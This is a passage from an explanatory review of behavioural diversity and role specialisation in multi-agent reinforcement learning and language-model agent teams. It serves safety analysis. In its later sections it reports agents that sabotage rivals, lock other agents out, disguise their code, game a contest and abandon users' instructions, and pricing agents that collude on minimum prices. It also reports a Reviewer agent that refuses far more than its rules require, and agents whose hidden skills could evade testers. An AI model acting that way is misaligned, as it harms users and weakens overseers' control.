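$\mathrm{SND}_{\mathrm{des}}$ is the chosen value, and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. The rescaling works because multiplying every deviation by three triples every distance between agents.

Take two agents that move along a line, each towards its own goal. An action of +1 is full speed to the right and −1 is full speed to the left. Suppose the agents encounter just two kinds of situation and the designer wants a diversity of 0.6. The numbers are invented:

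| Position of the agents | Shared part | Deviations before rescaling | Distance before | Actions after rescaling | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the goals | 0 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6 and −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Left of both goals | +0.7 | +0.1 and +0.1 | 0 | +1.0 and +1.0 | 0 |

The average distance before rescaling is 0.2, so DiCo multiplies the deviations by $0.6/0.2=3$. The distance between the agents is then 1.2 in one situation and 0 in the other, which gives the intended average of $(1.2+0)/2=0.6$. DiCo fixes only this average, and training determines how much the agents differ in each situation.

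Bettini and colleagues found this pattern when they trained two agents on a similar task in two dimensions. With diversity set to zero, both agents stopped halfway between the goals. At higher settings, the agents learned to act differently between the goals, where they had to go in opposite directions, and alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

The right diversity setting can also lead to better strategies. In a game of tag, two chasers with unconstrained separate policies reached a diversity of 0.3 and just ran after their target. With diversity set to 0.6, their reward almost doubled, and they learned to trap the target between them and cut off its escape. In another task, agents did better when their diversity was held below the level they would otherwise have reached. The designer therefore has to know something about the task or try several values.

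DiCo allows only sets of policies with a chosen level of diversity and, unlike EOI and R3DM, adds nothing to the reward. Agents with the same goal must find different ways to reach it if the chosen level requires them to differ.

### A goalkeeper nobody asked for

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) tested the method on a harder task, football. They trained teams of two and five players against opponents that followed hand-written rules. All players on a team had identical bodies and shared a reward based mainly on goals scored and conceded.

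An intermediate amount of difference between players worked best. When teams of two could only push the ball, a diversity of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Players that shared one policy often all chased the ball. With five players, these teams averaged a score of 0.75, where 1 means winning every match, while teams with controlled diversity scored close to 1. When the players could also kick, five players with unconstrained separate policies became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the game.

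In each of the diverse five-player teams that the researchers examined, one player became a goalkeeper. It stayed near its own goal and blocked attacks, although the reward included nothing specific to that position. Pairwise comparisons of the players' policies showed that the goalkeeper's was far from all the others.

Yu and colleagues' shared policy did very well at football, which seems to conflict with these results, but it was tested on short attacking drills, while Bettini's teams also had to defend. Bettini's shared policy also gave the same action to any two players in the same situation, so it could not make one of them the goalkeeper. In a separate task, agents searched four corridors for food, and Bettini and colleagues gave a shared network the number of the agent it was controlling. The network could then learn several behaviours, as Terry and colleagues had proved possible,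 but it learned more slowly and found less food than agents that DiCo forced to differ.

### Skills that survive without being needed

The most important experiment for safety in the football study does not involve football. Two robots of different sizes, connected by a link, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. Bettini and colleagues changed the gaps during training and compared a team that shared one network with a team of two separate networks, whose diversity they left unconstrained:

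| Training iterations | Gaps | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Learns the task | Learn the task, with little diversity |
| 100–700 | One too narrow for the larger robot | Succeeds about half the time | Learn to send the larger robot through the wider gap |
| 700–900 | Both wide again | Succeeds | Succeed, and remain diverse |
| From 900 | One narrow again | Succeeds about half the time | Succeed without any loss |

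From iteration 700 to 900, the two teams performed equally well, but only one could cope with a narrow gap, a skill it had kept but no longer needed. Perhaps the larger robot kept heading for the same gap, which does no harm when both gaps are wide. The results held across six training runs. Bettini and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in robots that learned to fly in formation through wind.

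The separate networks still had the skill after 200 iterations without the obstacle, which is evidence that they retained it, though they might have lost it after a much longer break. The comparison does not show that separate networks retain skills better than a shared network, because the shared network never learned the skill.

A tester who evaluated the two teams at iteration 800, when both gaps were wide, would have seen equal performance and might have concluded that the teams had equal abilities. Testers could miss a dangerous skill in the same way. Suppose some agents learn to get around a security check during training, and the developer later removes the check. The agents may stop showing the skill because nothing requires it, then use it again when a similar check appears. A thorough test should therefore recreate conditions from the whole of training, including temporary ones.

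Diversity can help to decide where to look. The two separate networks still had high diversity at iteration 800, which suggested that they differed in some way but not how. Low diversity would have been less informative, because agents that all share the same hidden skill are not diverse at all.

### Switching behaviour when something happens

DiCo gives each agent its own deviation, so an agent cannot easily take over another's role partway through a task. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) remove this link between agent and behaviour by training a single network to produce behaviours for the whole team. The network produces them again whenever an event changes the task, such as a door opening or a teammate joining.

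The agents share most of their policy. When an event occurs, a central network takes each agent's observation and the type of event as input, and produces a small set of extra weights for each agent's last layer. Each agent keeps these weights until the next event. The roles arise during the task, but the central network learned which behaviours to produce during training.

Büchi and colleagues also replaced system neural diversity, which compares fixed agents. They give an example in which the policies count as identical under that measure even though the team behaves diversely throughout an episode. Their own measure, neural manifold diversity, is the average distance between the behaviours the team uses, regardless of which agents use them. The designer sets the diversity value, and the method rescales the extra weights to match it, much as DiCo rescales its deviations. Of the methods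 they tested, only this one solved tasks in which agents had to change roles in sequence.

This flexibility makes it harder to remove a skill, as with the cooks that share a network, because the central network can give one agent's behaviour to another at the next event. But the designer defines which events count, and that list is a good starting point for tests. Testing each event once may not be enough, because the agents' behaviour can depend on the situation as well as the event.

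### Which roles, and who gets them

The designer of a DiCo team can set its diversity exactly, but many different teams have the same diversity. If two agents swap policies, the distances between the team's policies stay the same. Five agents can hold five different policies in 120 arrangements, all with the same diversity. In the football study, the goalkeeper was player 3 in one team and player 5 in another.

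The setting also doesn't determine what the roles are. The distance between two actions depends on the actions themselves, not on their consequences, so a slight difference in steering counts as small even when it can decide whether a robot hits someone. Two teams could therefore have the same diversity even if only one contains a dangerous specialist.

Bettini and colleagues suggest that an upper limit on diversity could keep agents from straying too far from a known safe strategy. But the limit applies to the distances between agents, so the shared part of their policies can still change in training. If all the agents become dangerous in the same way, their diversity stays at zero. The limit would protect a safe strategy only if the designer also froze the shared part and limited each agent's own deviation from it.

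Methods that reward distinct roles also leave these choices to training. The designer can choose the number of roles in R3DM, but the agents' histories determine what the groups contain. RODE offers a little more control because it fixes each role's set of actions early, after 50,000 steps of experience, and the agents then learn to use it. A developer could inspect the sets at that point and change any that combine actions no single agent should have together. However, an agent might still receive several roles during a task and so get all of those actions.

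## Teams trained apart: why the same training gives different roles

Bettini's football teams all trained in the same way, but the same player did not always become the goalkeeper. This can happen whenever two agents could swap jobs with no loss. Both arrangements earn the same reward, so chance events early in training determine which one the agents adopt. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. In most of the experiments below, the agents learn their roles in training, and those roles stay in their weights.

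Agents that trained together get a self-play score when they work together. To find out how much two training runs differ, researchers pair an agent from one run with an agent from the other and measure their cross-play score. If that score is much lower than the self-play score, the agents depend on something that only their own partners learned.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

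Two players that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so another pair will probably settle on a different one. When a player from one pair meets a player from the other, the expected reward is

$$9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.11.$$

If both had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9. Partners who train together can earn more by agreeing on any other lever, but the tenth is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one they can both single out.

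Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes agents find such choices. In every training game it shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player, so one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. A habit of pulling lever 3 then earns only 0.11 in training too. Shuffling doesn't affect the tenth lever, and both players learn to pull it. The method looks for the policy

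$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged. The designer has to supply that set. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, trained agents to discover a broader set of relabellings themselves, and these agents worked better with strangers than agents that used only the game's exact symmetries.

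### Two agents, two jobs

Now suppose cooks A and B earn 1 if one of them cooks and the other serves, and 0 if both do the same job. Each training run ends in one of two arrangements with equal probability. If cook A comes from one run and cook B from another, there are four equally likely cases:

| A's team learned | B's team learned | What A and B do together | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooks, B serves | A cooks, B serves | A cooks, B serves | 1 |
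| A cooks, B serves | A serves, B cooks | Both cook | 0 |
| A serves, B cooks | A cooks, B serves | Both serve | 0 |
| A serves, B cooks | A serves, B cooks | A serves, B cooks | 1 |

Every team earns a reward of 1 with its own members, but half of the mixed teams clash. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Robots from separate training runs would crash half the time.

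The two agents can't coordinate by both choosing the same option, as they could with the tenth lever, because the team needs both jobs done. Agents that haven't trained together can still divide the work during the task. Each picks a job at random, and if they pick the same one, they both pick again. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so on average they fail once before they succeed.

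Once two agents have taken different jobs, they must either both keep them or both swap every round. If one keeps its job and the other swaps, they clash again. Treutlein and colleagues found this flaw in Other-Play using a two-round lever game. Players who matched by luck in the first round could both repeat their choice or both switch. The two policies scored equally under Other-Play, and separate runs learned different ones. A shared rule for breaking such ties brought cross-play scores, which come from pairing agents trained in separate runs, close to the optimum. But Treutlein and colleagues concede that this research is trying to do without arbitrary rules agreed in advance.

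A lasting difference between the agents can also settle the matter, even if it has nothing to do with the choice. In another of their games, one player had an extra task in the last round. When the players failed to match in the first round, one of them had to switch levers, and one of the two possible arrangements dominated across training runs. (Copies of one language model can also get stuck on the same choice, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that one bit of difference in their descriptions is enough to separate them.)

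### From 2.5 to 24.5 in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. They all have the same job, so the game is evidence about arbitrary choices in general more than about roles. The meaning of a hint differs between training runs. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to get its partner to discard a card, but an agent from another run understood the same hint as an instruction to play a different card.

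These are scores for two players, including those of later methods:

| Training method | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, the leading method at the time | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with Other-Play and card prediction | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| PPO with a small entropy bonus | 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
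| PPO with a larger entropy bonus | 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. Without Other-Play, it raised the cross-play score to 17.65, higher than Other-Play did alone. In a test by Hu and colleagues, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a standard one.

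*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that keeps agents from giving their moves hidden meanings. Each agent learns to choose its moves as if a random player had made all the earlier ones, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. The paper proves that this procedure has a single solution, so in principle every training run reaches the same policy. Agents trained this way scored 20.92 in self-play. Repeating the procedure with the new policy in place of the random player adds conventions in a controlled way and produced the higher scores in the table.

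The best scores come from a much simpler change. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO and increased its entropy bonus, a standard training term that favours keeping an agent's actions random. The bonus counters the feedback that separated the two identical cooks by pulling small chance preferences back towards even odds. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. Forkel and colleagues proved that a strong enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, at least when the policy is a simple table of probabilities and the training steps are infinitely small.

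The bonus does not help in every game. In the lever game, against a partner that pulls all ten levers about equally often, each of the nine equal levers earns about 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09. Agents with a strong bonus would prefer the nine, and strangers would still earn 0.11. The bonus also would not help two cooks who have only one chance to choose, since they would still clash half the time if each chose with even odds. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

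### Training in many kitchens

Another way to prevent arbitrary habits is to keep changing the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first tried this in a game much like the one with two jobs. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, each equally far from both agents. They lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points for each step they occupy different green squares. A perfect pair reaches the squares in three steps, then gains a net 2 points per step for the remaining 97. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, it scores $(97 \times 2 - 3)/200 = 0.955$.

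Agents that always trained on this grid learned fixed habits, such as red going up and blue going down, and did badly with strangers. Jha and colleagues trained other agents on grids with random starting positions and goals, leaving out the test grid. Although each of these agents trained only with a copy of itself, they scored 0.931 with strangers. In a harder version with four possible arrangements, they scored 0.404. Agents that had trained on the test grid scored 0.251 if they had practised with a range of partners and 0.083 if they had not.

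A fixed rule such as "red goes up" doesn't work when the squares keep moving. On most random grids, one agent is closer to one of the squares, so distance can often decide who goes where. The agents probably also learned to watch their partners, because versions without memory could not earn a positive reward. Training gave the agents a general rule for dividing the squares, and they worked out the actual division during the task. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) pursues the same aim by letting agents read each other's attention while they play.

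Jha and colleagues then trained cooks for 3 billion steps in Overcooked, in kitchens made by a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different ones. In five standard kitchens they had never seen, these cooks did better with partners they hadn't trained with than cooks trained there by three other methods. In 100 new kitchens, cooks from two of those three methods scored zero.

The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. The cooks from varied kitchens scored higher than those that had trained with many partners, but lower than those from E3T. That method makes the training partner partly random, and its cooks had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. Participants still rated the cooks from varied kitchens as better partners on measures such as adaptability and enjoyment, and these cooks bumped into people the least.

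A low cross-play score doesn't always mean that roles clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the standard kitchens arose because a stranger's slightly different movements put cooks in situations they had never seen. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, ten teams averaged 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play. When Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that had come up when strangers played together, cross-play rose to 140, even though each team still trained only with its own members. Training in varied kitchens may also help by showing cooks more situations.

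### Three kinds of unpredictability

Suppose a developer trains two cooks four times, with these invented results:

| Run | Cook A | Cook B | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooks | Serves | 20 |
| 2 | Serves | Cooks | 20 |
| 3 | Does both | Does both | 20 |
| 4 | Cooks | Serves | 12 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in which agent holds each role. Run 3 has a different set of roles. Run 4 has the same roles as run 1, held by the same agents, but the team achieves less.

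Who holds a role can vary widely while the team's results barely change. The teams of three that Radke and colleagues trained on Cleanup consistently reached the highest harvest, whichever agents did the cleaning. The set of roles can vary too. In Mieczkowski's smallest three-onion kitchen, some runs apparently produced generalists and others specialists. In Hanabi, a stable score reveals little about what agents have learned. With four players and a small entropy bonus, Forkel's teams averaged 24.59 in self-play, with a standard error of 0.04, but only 0.31 in cross-play, where agents from separately trained teams play together.

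Differences between training runs matter if the developer retrains the population after testing it, but not if the developer deploys the tested weights. A change in who holds each role is fairly easy to deal with. A monitor attached to cook A to watch the stove may now be watching the server, but the developer can check who uses the stove and move the monitor. A change in the set of roles is more serious, because the new population may contain a role that nobody has tested, such as one agent that controls all the others' access to a tool, and the change may not show up in the team's score. The set of roles is therefore the most important thing to check across repeated runs when a safety test covers only one trained population.

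A single training run is a poor test for dangerous roles. If a quarter of runs produce one, testing one population misses it 75% of the time, while testing eight independent populations misses it about 10% of the time ($0.75^8$). Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found that cross-play scores in the game Yokai tend to fall into separate clusters, so a small sample can miss some of them. They trained eight agent pairs with each of 22 versions of Other-Play and kept the 11 that played competently. In one of these, three of the eight pairs were noticeably weaker than the rest. But changing the details of the code made almost no further difference. Agents scored 4.89 with partners they hadn't trained with from the same version, and 4.85 with partners from other versions. At least for this method and game, repeated runs of one program are a reasonable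 substitute for programs by different developers.

Cross-play can also help show what has changed between runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the scores of all pairs to sort policies by the conventions they follow. A developer could do something similar with roles by pairing agents by job instead of by number. In the table above, cook A from run 1 cooks and cook A from run 2 serves. If those two work well together, the runs probably differ only in who holds each role. If they fail, the developer would have to find out whether the jobs themselves have changed or the agents are in unfamiliar situations.

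## Language-model teams that divide work without being trained as a team

Agents from separate training runs clash because their weights encode different habits. Copies of one language model have the same weights, and in the experiments below those weights stay fixed while the agents work, so any specialization is context-level. Some of these teams developed roles during the task, and designers assigned roles to the others.

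### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. The agents built their own tools and, although nobody assigned roles, came to specialize in particular types of flaw.

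With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the team found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or about 10 per million. In the usual method, independent agents each search a part of the code chosen in advance, and they found 21 flaws over 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million.

Most of this difference probably comes from where the agents searched rather than from roles. About half of the team's flaws lay outside the core directories, the only places where the independent agents were told to look. In those directories, the team found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so each found some that the other missed.

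The team differed from the independent agents in three ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization. Its members could choose where to search, they could talk to each other, and they specialized. A fairer test would let independent agents search anywhere, or stop the team's members from specializing. Anthropic mentions the specialization in only one sentence and gives no measure of it. Counting the types of flaw each agent found and calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' distributions would show how far they had divided the work. Giving one agent's notes and tools to a fresh copy would show whether the copy gains the same skill, as it should if the weights are the same.

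### Games built by up to 80 agents

Writing one large program together is harder than searching for flaws, because each part has to fit the others, whereas an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's search. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. It prompted some teams simply to form groups and work together. It gave others a prompt listing the groups to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. For a third group of teams, it used a prompt that made one agent the CEO and instructed the rest to take assignments from it.

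The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, and their interfaces were baffling. This is only weak evidence that assigned roles don't matter, because the agents may lack the taste to make a good game however they are organized, which would hide any benefit of a better organization.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference to how the agents worked together. Anthropic tracked how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the teams merged, and how much code the agents shared. An agent's sharing score for one file is the fraction of the file that others wrote. Its overall score averages these fractions, giving more weight to files where it wrote more of the code. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, equally long one scores

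$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

while an agent that wrote half of each scores 0.5.

Agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 worked on the same files as their teammates, but their changes often conflicted and were abandoned. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and merged few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

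Agents that keep to their own files are dividing the work, though more by area of the code than by type of task. This makes collisions rare, but it also means that few other agents have worked on any given piece of code. A developer worried about a harmful change may therefore find the sharing score useful for deciding which files need an outside reviewer.

### How copies can be alike and still specialize

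In the same experiments, agents sometimes made very similar choices. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same moment and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, agents who were given no guidance on subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

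One policy can produce both this and specialization, because copies tend to act alike when they have read the same things and can act differently once their contexts differ. At the start of a task, almost nothing distinguishes them. After one posts "I am checking how the program reads files", the others read a forum that includes that post, which wasn't there when the first copy read it.

Suppose two copies of a model have to split cooking and serving, and each chooses to cook with probability $p$. If they choose at the same time, they take different jobs with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is one half when each picks at random ($p = 0.5$). If both strongly prefer cooking, with $p = 0.9$, they succeed only 18% of the time and need between five and six attempts on average. At $p = 0.99$, they need about 50.

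If the copies instead choose one after the other and write down what they have taken, the first cooks, and the second reads the note and serves. This works on the first attempt, however strong their shared preference is. Both copies follow the same rule of taking the best unclaimed job. A shared preference may even help, since copies are likely to interpret one another's notes correctly.

A forum alone is not enough to make agents divide work. The agents that built ray tracers could also talk to each other, yet those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. One likely reason is that nothing penalized duplication, since two impressive ray tracers are as good as one ray tracer and one compiler. In the flaw search, the arbiter accepted only new flaws, so repeating another agent's find wasted effort. This fits Li's result with forecasting agents, which specialized when copying their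 neighbours left them worse off.

Conformity can also make a shared resource unusable. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. This habit would have been a nuisance in one agent, but because every agent had it, the whole system failed.

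Dividing work can also harm outsiders. In one pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches". By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Splitting a market into niches is a form of specialization, but it would protect these sellers from competition at their customers' expense.

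### Roles that outlast a conversation

Context-level roles can last if the agents keep records. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The underlying model has no memory between sessions, so at the start of each one the system gives the agent files that describe who it is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite those files, so a small change in how it describes itself can affect what it does next, and what it does can in turn shape the next version of the description.

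One agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote its file as a greeting to the self that would wake next. Masumori and colleagues report that the six agents became distinct individuals and developed a social structure.

They call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They added tools and processes during the run, often at the agents' request, and the agents could find out that they were part of a study. The individual histories therefore show one way differences can build up, but not how often this would happen in identical agents left alone. The histories also suggest that a developer who wants to reset an agent's role should check the files the agent has written for itself, because restarting the model will not remove them.

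### Different knowledge and conflicting orders

If an agent's role depends on its context, the team benefits only when the agent passes on what it alone knows. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option, while the facts held by only one agent favored the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of the 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

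A team can include an expert and still make the decision it would have made without one. Agents kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the group seemed to agree. This matters when one copy of a model has the job of looking for danger, because the team can ignore the decisive evidence even if that copy finds it.

Conflicting instructions had stronger effects in another of Anthropic's experiments. Three copies of one model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different language, and at first none knew about the others. All three quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their rivals. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

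In many runs, one agent ended the fight by removing the others' access to the machine. In other runs, all but one gave up. The designers had assigned the conflicting goals, but the positions of winner and loser arose during the four-hour task. These positions resemble the ranks in Chicken Coop, but training stored those ranks in the agents' weights, while the winner's advantage here came from its permissions on one computer. Restoring the others' access would undo that advantage.

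Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions and let the Rust agent take over the program.

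That outcome is peaceful, but one agent still controls a program that other users had asked their agents to convert differently. A safety test that counted only sabotage would score this as a success. The simplest way to prevent both outcomes is to deny agents the power to remove each other's access and to send conflicts over goals to a person.

### Who gets to direct the others

Agents can also gain influence by making suggestions. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* simulates a village of 18 language-model agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belong to two families of six, and the other six have no family. In each round, agents who trust one another tend to form communities. Community members make speeches and propose how each member should divide its labour among three goods, and then each agent decides for itself. The community pools what it produces and shares it out according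 to members' preferences.

The study's scores of 0.972 and 0.985 for how firmly the division of labour was fixed measure what it calls lock-in. This is a cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{lock-in} = \frac{x \cdot s}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}.$$

Here $s$ lists the agent's skill at producing each good. In one place the study defines $x$ as the agent's preferences for the three goods, and in another as its division of labour. The score is 1 when $s$ and $x$ are in the same proportions.

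Either way, a high score does not show that agents have different jobs. Skills in this village grow with practice, because each round adds the share of labour an agent spent on a good to its skill at producing it. Take two agents that start with a skill of 2 at everything and like all three goods equally:

| Labour in every round | Skills after 30 rounds | Lock-in, using labour | Lock-in, using preferences |
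|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first good | 32, 2, 2 | 0.996 | 0.65 |
| Split evenly | 12, 12, 12 | 1 | 1 |

The complete generalist scores higher than the complete specialist by both definitions. A village of 18 such generalists would have a lock-in of 1 with no division of labour. The high scores show that the agents' skills had come to match their work or their tastes. Better evidence of specialization would be how unevenly each agent spread its labour, combined with a comparison between agents.

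The agents also have a built-in social mechanism. After each round, they rate the emotional meaning of one another's actions, judge one another's conduct, and update their trust in each other. Removing the whole mechanism barely changed lock-in, which was 0.971 with it and 0.979 without it for DeepSeek-V3, the main model, and 0.833 in both cases for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

Authority depended on the mechanism much more. An agent has high authority in this study if others end up dividing their labour as it proposed. Without the social mechanism, average authority fell by 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% for Gemini. Proposals from one family to the other fell from 6.9% of the total to 0.7% for DeepSeek-V3. (The study gives the same lock-in, authority and proposal figures for GPT-4o-mini as for DeepSeek-V3, to the last decimal. That may be an error, so it is safer to count this as evidence from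 two models.)

The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority. How elaborately they spoke, how well off they were and how much they trusted their community had no clear independent effect. The link between proposals and authority is partly built into the measure, because an agent that proposes nothing to others has zero authority by definition. Without the social mechanism, agents directed more of their proposals at themselves, so the same rule probably explains some of the fall in authority.

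Even so, the result suggests that developers could spot an influential agent before anyone gives it a title, by logging who proposes work and who adopts the proposals. Nobody in the village could give orders, and an agent gained influence by repeatedly setting the agenda. In Avalon-M1, by contrast, the hierarchy developed over training.

### What a job title changes

Many designers give agents job titles. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested the effect of a job title alone. They had single agents running GPT-4o-mini write programs that make predictions from five datasets. The prompt called the agent a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no title.

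The titles made almost no difference. On a task that predicted star ratings from the review site Yelp, the programs had an F1 score of 41.9 out of 100 with every title and without one. (F1 combines the share of a program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Asking the agent to make its own plan first did not help either. Adding an expert's step-by-step procedure to the prompt raised the score to 96 without a title and 100 with any of the four titles.

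Orogat and colleagues gave some agents a tool that described the data, such as how many values were missing, with mixed results. Scores rose from 37.3 to between 62 and 78.6 on a task about Wi-Fi, but fell from about 35 to as low as 18.7 on one about information-technology jobs in Europe. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between titles mean little, but the jump from the expert procedure is far too large to dismiss.

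These results suggest that job titles are a poor guide to what agents can do. An agent called "engineer" may be interchangeable with one called "researcher", yet differ greatly from another "engineer" if only one of the two has the right procedure or tool. The agents worked alone, however, and a title may be more useful in a team, where it can tell the others whom to ask.

### What happens when the roles are deleted

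In teams, a role description can also affect how an agent uses its power over the others' work. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, studied a common arrangement of three agents that run the same model. A Planner breaks up a mathematics problem, an Executor solves it and a Reviewer checks the answer. The team has six cycles. If the Reviewer approves the answer, it goes to an evaluator that has the correct solution. If the evaluator rejects it, the team gets a hint and can try again.

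The researchers then replaced the three role prompts with a single one that told every agent to continue the work and give its best answer. They kept the model, the order of turns and the number of calls the same, and the third agent still decided when the team submitted an answer. These are the results for the gemma-4 model on 1,600 competition problems:

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
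| First cycles in which all three agents gave an answer | 0% | 97% |
| Wrong first answers that the team later corrected | 22% | 61% |
| Answers submitted per run that began with a wrong answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Final accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |

Without roles, the agents stopped dividing the work and mostly solved the whole problem three times in a row, which the new prompt encouraged by asking every agent for an answer. Their first submitted answers were still right just as often. That makes sense when one model plays every part, because the Planner can solve the problem as well as the Executor can.

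The roles made the team worse at recovering from mistakes because the Reviewer was reluctant to approve. Its instructions forbade approval immediately after a rejection, but this rule accounted for only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the team without roles. In 84 of the 316 runs that began with a wrong answer, the team submitted nothing in any of the six cycles and so received no hints.

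To check this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts the same but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 of the problems, the share of mistakes corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The increase is large, though the test covered one model on one set of problems.

They also tried enforcing the roles through software. The Planner had to fill in a form with no space for an answer, so it could not give one. A separate model that judged samples of the work still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first cycles. This is possible because an agent can do another agent's job without writing down the result. Between 8% and 17% of the enforced runs also never finished, because an agent kept producing output that broke the rules of the form.

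The evaluator in these tests knew the right answer and did not penalize wrong ones, so the best policy was to submit often. The Reviewer's caution would be valuable if each submission were a payment or a command to a machine. Naming one agent "Reviewer" gave it control over everything the team sent out and made it use that control far more strictly than its instructions required, and this finding carries over to such systems. Developers should therefore test how often a gatekeeper rejects submissions and how those rejections affect the team.

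### One lead and 999 helpers

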